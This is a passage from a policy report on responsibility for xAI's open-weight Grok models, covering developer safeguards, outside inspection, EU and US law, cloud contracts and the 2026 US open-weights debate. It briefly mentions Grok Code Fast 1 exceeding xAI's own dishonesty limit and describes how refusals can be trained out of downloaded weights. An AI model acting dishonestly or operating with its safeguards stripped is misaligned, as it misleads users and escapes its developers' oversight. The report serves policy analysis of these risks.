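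Tse and colleagues describe two other safeguards that are further from use. A developer could build a model that stores certain abilities in separate parts and leave those parts out of the download, but researchers have demonstrated this only in small models. A developer could also release weights that run only with an authorized decryption key, which researchers have not demonstrated in any leading model.

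### What other developers supply with their weights

Developers report little use of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer, none of them xAI. Six mention choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentions tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reports testing an altered version of its model. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may use safeguards they don't write about.

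Developers more often supply tools that work alongside the weights. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy that the host writes. All three are free to download, and a host runs them on its own machines, much as Microsoft runs its filters on Azure. Meta and Google have also published tests of how often their released models refuse unsafe requests.

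Developers sometimes supply a reference prompt too. Meta's original example code for Llama 2 included a system prompt asking for safe and respectful answers. Meta soon stopped using it by default because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Hosts could still add it, but using a supplied prompt is optional, and people drop it when it becomes annoying.

| Model and developer | Safety filtering of training data | Published refusal tests | Tests of an altered version | Filter model from the developer |
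|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, xAI | Not reported | None; a base model has no trained refusals | None | None |
| Grok 2.5, xAI | Not reported | None | None | None |
| Llama, Meta | Mentioned without details | Yes | None reported | Llama Guard |
| Gemma, Google | Mentioned briefly | Yes | None reported | ShieldGemma |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI | Described; some biology data halved | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | gpt-oss-safeguard, released later |

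A supplied filter protects people only if whoever runs the model uses it. As with Oracle's ApplyGuardrails, the host's software has to call the filter and act on the result, and the main model's weights don't depend on it. A fraudster with a home computer won't install one. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable.

They are still worth supplying. Tse and colleagues argue that they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on. The start-up whose Grok 2.5 chatbot wrote fraudulent emails wasn't trying to do harm and might well have switched on a filter that came with the model, but xAI leaves hosts to find their own.

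A competent host can make up for much of this, because Llama Guard can also screen requests to Grok 2.5 or Grok-1. But the host still wouldn't have xAI's own weapons filters, and it would have to run its own tests to find out how well a general filter covers the requests that Grok 2.5 fails to refuse.

A developer can also release a model in stages and look for problems while it can still change the plan. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is partly describing its own good practice. The public used Grok 2.5 for a year before xAI released the weights, which could have served the same purpose, but xAI published no findings from that year with the weights.

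### Has outside inspection made Grok safer?

Supporters of open weights argue that openness is itself a safeguard, because outsiders can find faults that the developer missed or did not disclose. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives this argument some support. In its sample of papers, researchers with closed models almost only wrote prompts, while those with open models could also train them further and study how their internal workings produce their behaviour.

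Researchers learned through tampering experiments how fragile refusals are, largely because they had access to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could check and extend the work. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Outside testers can also attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, which is a more realistic test than sending prompts to a company's server.

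Tse and colleagues support the argument but warn that the benefit is "not automatic", because it depends on people with the skill and coordination to act on what they find. Grok's record supports that warning. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) used the weights of Grok-1, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE to compare how the experts inside such models differ and how they respond to text. This work is useful and would have been impossible through an API, but it concerns model design rather than safety. The main safety result is the Vector Institute's toxicity test, which only required the model to continue sentences.

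There is even less evidence on Grok 2.5. No prominent study appears to have measured its refusals or how much tampering they withstand. Outsiders have learned far more about the safety of Grok's closed versions, through tests by Stanford, Microsoft and the AI Security Leaderboard.

This is probably because researchers had more reason to study Grok 4, xAI's current product, than Grok 2.5, which was already outdated and awkward to run. Researchers studying refusals can choose a smaller model whose developer also publishes the base version, which lets them see what post-training changed. The licence may put off others. Casper and colleagues complain that some major developers' legal terms discourage good-faith tests of their safeguards, and xAI's unclear rule on respecting "guardrails" could have that effect.

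An inspection that found a fault in Grok's downloadable weights would help users less than one that found a fault in a hosted model. If someone found that Grok 2.5 gave dangerous medical advice in Spanish, xAI could publish corrected weights, but each person with a copy would have to choose to replace it. The discovery would be more useful to xAI, which could check whether its newer models had the same fault.

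xAI could make such discoveries more likely at little cost. It could state that the licence allows safety research, including research that removes the refusals, and publish the base version of Grok 2.5 next to the post-trained one. The base version would carry some risk of its own, but probably not much, since anyone who wants a Grok without refusals can already train them out of the version he has.

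## Who is responsible when someone else runs Grok

xAI could clarify its licence and publish more about its open models voluntarily. What it must do depends on its own published framework, the laws where people use Grok, and the contracts between cloud companies and their customers.

### What xAI has committed itself to

xAI last updated its framework for severe risks on 30 December 2025, two days before California began requiring large AI developers to publish one. It relies on safety training, system prompts, and filters that check requests or answers about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

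The framework covers the "development, deployment, and release" of Grok, but xAI doesn't mention open weights or outside hosts in it. xAI comes closest when it says that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified. Its example is giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted defenders, which is far more restricted than a public download.

xAI's 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries is hard to apply when another company runs Grok. xAI sets the limit for deploying a "system". If the system includes xAI's filters, a cloud company that runs the same weights without them has a different system, which xAI hasn't promised to test. If the limit applies however others run the model, xAI should be testing Grok without its prefix and filters, but it has published very little such testing.

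xAI's emergency plan has a similar problem. If xAI learns of an imminent threat, it may notify the police, cut off the accounts involved, shut the system down and review what happened. On Azure the accounts and machines belong to Microsoft, so xAI would have to ask Microsoft to act. If someone is running a downloaded copy, xAI could only notify the police and review what happened.

xAI also says its security is good enough to keep a motivated thief from stealing its weights, unless the thief works for a government. Yet it gives away the weights of older models, and the framework contains no test for deciding when weights no longer need guarding.

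### The EU AI Act and Grok 2.5

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. In an example from its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that uploads its model to another company's repository as the provider. Grok 2.5 fits this example, so the duties fall on xAI and not on Hugging Face, which hosts the model.

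Third-party hosting doesn't usually change who is responsible for a model. A developer that supplies a model to another company in the EU remains the model's provider. The company that builds it into a product may become the provider of an AI system, which has separate duties. A developer can avoid responsibility in the EU by clearly excluding it, but xAI licensed Grok 2.5 worldwide.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

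**Systemic risk.** Providers have more duties if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. They must test the model against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last duty makes little sense for Grok 2.5, because anyone can download it.

xAI doesn't appear to have published the amount of computing it used for Grok 2.5. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company on disclosure, found no figure for Grok 3 either, only a claim of ten times the computing of earlier leading models. A rough calculation is still possible, because training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token of text. If Grok 2.5 uses only some of its 270 billion weights for each token, as Grok-1 does, it needs much more text to reach the same total.

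| Weights active for each token | Text needed to reach 10^25 operations | Text needed to reach 10^26, California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All 270 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | About 62 trillion tokens |
| A quarter, as in Grok-1 | About 25 trillion tokens | About 250 trillion tokens |

xAI puts its training datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" without giving a figure for each model. Both 6 and 25 trillion fall within that range, so Grok 2.5 could be on either side of the EU's line. Later training would push the total up somewhat. Even above the line, xAI could argue that a model from 2024 is no match for today's best, but it would have the extra duties until the Commission agreed.

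Providers of open-source models are exempt from writing the two sets of documentation and appointing an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission expects a qualifying licence to allow use "without any restrictions", apart from terms on attribution and on sharing the model under similar conditions. xAI's licence for Grok 2.5 ties commercial use to its acceptable use policy and forbids training other models, and either restriction seems enough to disqualify it. Grok-1's Apache 2.0 licence fits the Commission's criteria much better.

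Grok 2.5's licence is too restrictive for the exemption, so xAI owes companies that build on the model information about its abilities, limits and technical requirements. This would make up for some of what the sparse release page leaves out. But the evaluation results belong in the documentation that authorities can request, so a host might still never see how often the model refuses.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. xAI released the Grok 2.5 weights on 23 August 2025, three weeks too late for that release to qualify for the extension. However, the Commission counts from when a model first became available by any route, including an API or a chatbot, and xAI was already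 using this model in 2024. If Europeans could use it then, xAI probably has until August 2027. Otherwise the duties have applied since xAI released the weights.

**Modified versions.** A company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's guideline is whether the new training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. ModelScope's four-hour training run on Grok-1 used at most about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 900 times less than the lower threshold.

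Someone who trains the refusals out of Grok 2.5 would therefore almost never become its provider. The European Commission's criterion is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals might do that with very little computing, but the threshold is based on the amount of computing used, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Even a company that reaches it has to document only its own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk. The person who made the model more dangerous can therefore avoid a provider's duties, while the developer who has those duties has no control over the altered copy.

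Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which concerns models with systemic risk and may not apply to Grok 2.5. The duties that most clearly do apply are those on documentation and copyright, and for these xAI has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

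### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. xAI wrote its framework to comply with this law.

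xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and the consequence was mainly embarrassment. Covered developers now have a duty to follow their frameworks, so if one did the same today, the state attorney general could seek a penalty.

SB 53 does little to address ordinary misuse of a downloaded Grok. As xAI quotes the law, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The start-up's fraudulent emails would fall far short of this definition. Grok 2.5 is also almost certainly too small to count under the law, because it would have to have been trained on at least 62 trillion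 tokens of text to qualify.

SB 53 applies to the developer that trained the model, so a company that only hosts Grok has no duties under it. Making a frontier model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a developer can't avoid the law by giving the weights away. It's less clear whether releasing Grok 3's weights would trigger a new report, because people have been using that model since February 2025.

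Other state laws apply to the host. California's AB 2013 requires developers of public generative AI systems to summarize their training data, and it counts a company that substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning it, as a developer. A start-up that fine-tuned Grok 2.5 on its customer emails and offered the result to Californians would have to describe that data, though it probably wouldn't count as a provider under EU law. California's SB 243 requires anyone who operates a companion chatbot, whichever model it uses, to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, so developers and hosts who were only careless would rarely violate the ban.

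xAI's own disclosure under AB 2013 is short but contains one fact that matters for Grok 2.5. xAI says that it trained every Grok model except Grok-1 partly on data from users, and that its datasets may incidentally include personal information. This makes the possibility that a downloaded copy repeats private information more than theoretical, although nobody has shown that it happens.

### How Microsoft divides responsibility with its customers

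On Azure, contracts assign much of the responsibility that the laws leave open. Customers buy Grok from Microsoft under its terms, and Microsoft is responsible for running the model and the default filters. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services makes customers responsible for the finished application. They must test it, limit its inputs and outputs, ensure people can oversee it and give users a way to report problems. They are also responsible for what their users do with it.

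Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on Grok 4.3 without writing the safety message that Microsoft requires, and the assistant gives a distressed customer instructions for harming himself. Microsoft's filter should have caught the answer, but the insurer would be in a weak position in a dispute with Microsoft because it broke a written condition.

The injured man hasn't agreed to the contract, so it can't stop him from suing the insurer, Microsoft or xAI, though it can help decide which company ends up paying. Courts have had few chances to decide how to divide the blame in such a case.

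It makes sense for the insurer to be responsible for the application, because it knows its customers and what the assistant is for. But it knows much less about the model than Microsoft, which has the detailed test results behind its warnings, or xAI, which knows which safety text it used in training. A contract that leaves the insurer to write the safety message would be fairer if it also included a tested one.

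### The US debate over open weights in July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones in several areas. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

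The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The cloud ban would have controlled access to the models through the companies that host them. None of these measures was aimed at Grok, but the debate soon widened to whether the government should restrict open weights at all.

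Nearly 200 start-ups had also sent the White House a letter through the Little Tech Association on 22 July. According to Exame's *Imposto sobre IA* (2026), they asked that American developers remain free to publish weights unless the government could show that publication created a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. They accepted stricter rules for using models controlled by foreign adversaries in government systems and critical infrastructure, but argued that hosting or fine-tuning public weights inside the US shouldn't trigger those rules.

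Larger companies followed with a letter two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led it, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. They include Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, whose name is now part of xAI's trade name, but not Anthropic.

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its main counterargument is that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that more people can find and fix faults in open ones. Grok provides little support for that last point, since outsiders have found few safety problems by inspecting its weights.

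The signatories also defended distillation as a widely used technique and objected only to "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models. SpaceX's signature is a little awkward because the Grok 2.5 licence forbids using the model's outputs to train other large language models.

Business interests were involved throughout the dispute. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that many signatories profit from open models, and that OpenAI signed while reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on Chinese ones. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is weak evidence of how safe open weights are.

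The companies mostly won, as the White House moved from selective bans to making American models more competitive. On 4 August it told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese maker of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation.

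The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. A House report in November also recommended building up American alternatives.

This outcome does not require xAI to test a Grok model before publishing its weights. Musk signed an accord on safety audits with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a stricter law. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents.

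### The user, the host or the developer?

A user who asks Grok for a fraudulent email intends to steal, and fraud is already illegal whether the text comes from Grok, Kimi or a future model. Punishing that user puts no burden on the researchers and companies that use the same weights honestly.

Criminal law punishes people who misuse Grok only after the harm is done, and only if someone catches them, which is unlikely if they run the model at home. Society already accepts that some fraudsters escape and some victims lose money. Such failures are much harder to accept for a biological attack, where the damage could be enormous and the attacker may not care about prison. Criminal law also isn't much use against users who are merely careless, such as a start-up that forgets to add a filter.

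A company that hosts Grok for others can see requests, block them and close accounts. It earns money from the service, and a regulator can find it. Microsoft's default filters show that a host can apply safeguards to a model it didn't train. Companies that run models for their own use can do the same. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on several overlapping guardrails.

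The main objection to a strict duty on hosts is that it would burden the wrong people. A fraudster who can't get past Azure's filters can download a model and run it himself. Regulators can't measure this kind of use. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, but Uren notes that such figures leave out everyone running a model on their own machines. Strict duties could also drive out small hosts, while Microsoft could easily absorb the cost.

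This is a good reason to keep the duty modest, but not to drop it. Most people won't buy a server to avoid a filter, and it's reasonable to expect a host that serves the public to have a filter. The duty should also depend on what the host knows, because it's unfair to blame a small company for leaving out a safety prefix that the developer has never published.

As the developer, only xAI can filter Grok's training data, and it can test an altered version before anyone else has a copy. It takes less work for one company to do this once than for thousands of hosts each to work out what the model will do. These precautions need to come before release, because a developer can't undo one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give foreigners access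 to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off Grok 2.5 this way, because its weights are public.

The argument against holding developers responsible is that they can't supervise strangers. If xAI had to pay for every crime committed with a downloaded copy of Grok, it would stop publishing weights, and criminals would use a Chinese model instead. American rules on releasing weights don't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Honest researchers and small companies would lose more than the criminals.

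This argument is convincing against making developers liable for whatever others do, but much less so against a duty to test before release. OpenAI tested an altered version of gpt-oss first and still released the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

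Under the start-ups' rule, the government would have to prove the danger before restricting a release. Only the developer has the weights at that point, so the government would often depend on the company for the evidence. Requiring the developer to test the model before release and publish a summary would solve this without banning anything. Grok 3 is the obvious place to start, because xAI has apparently not published its weights yet.
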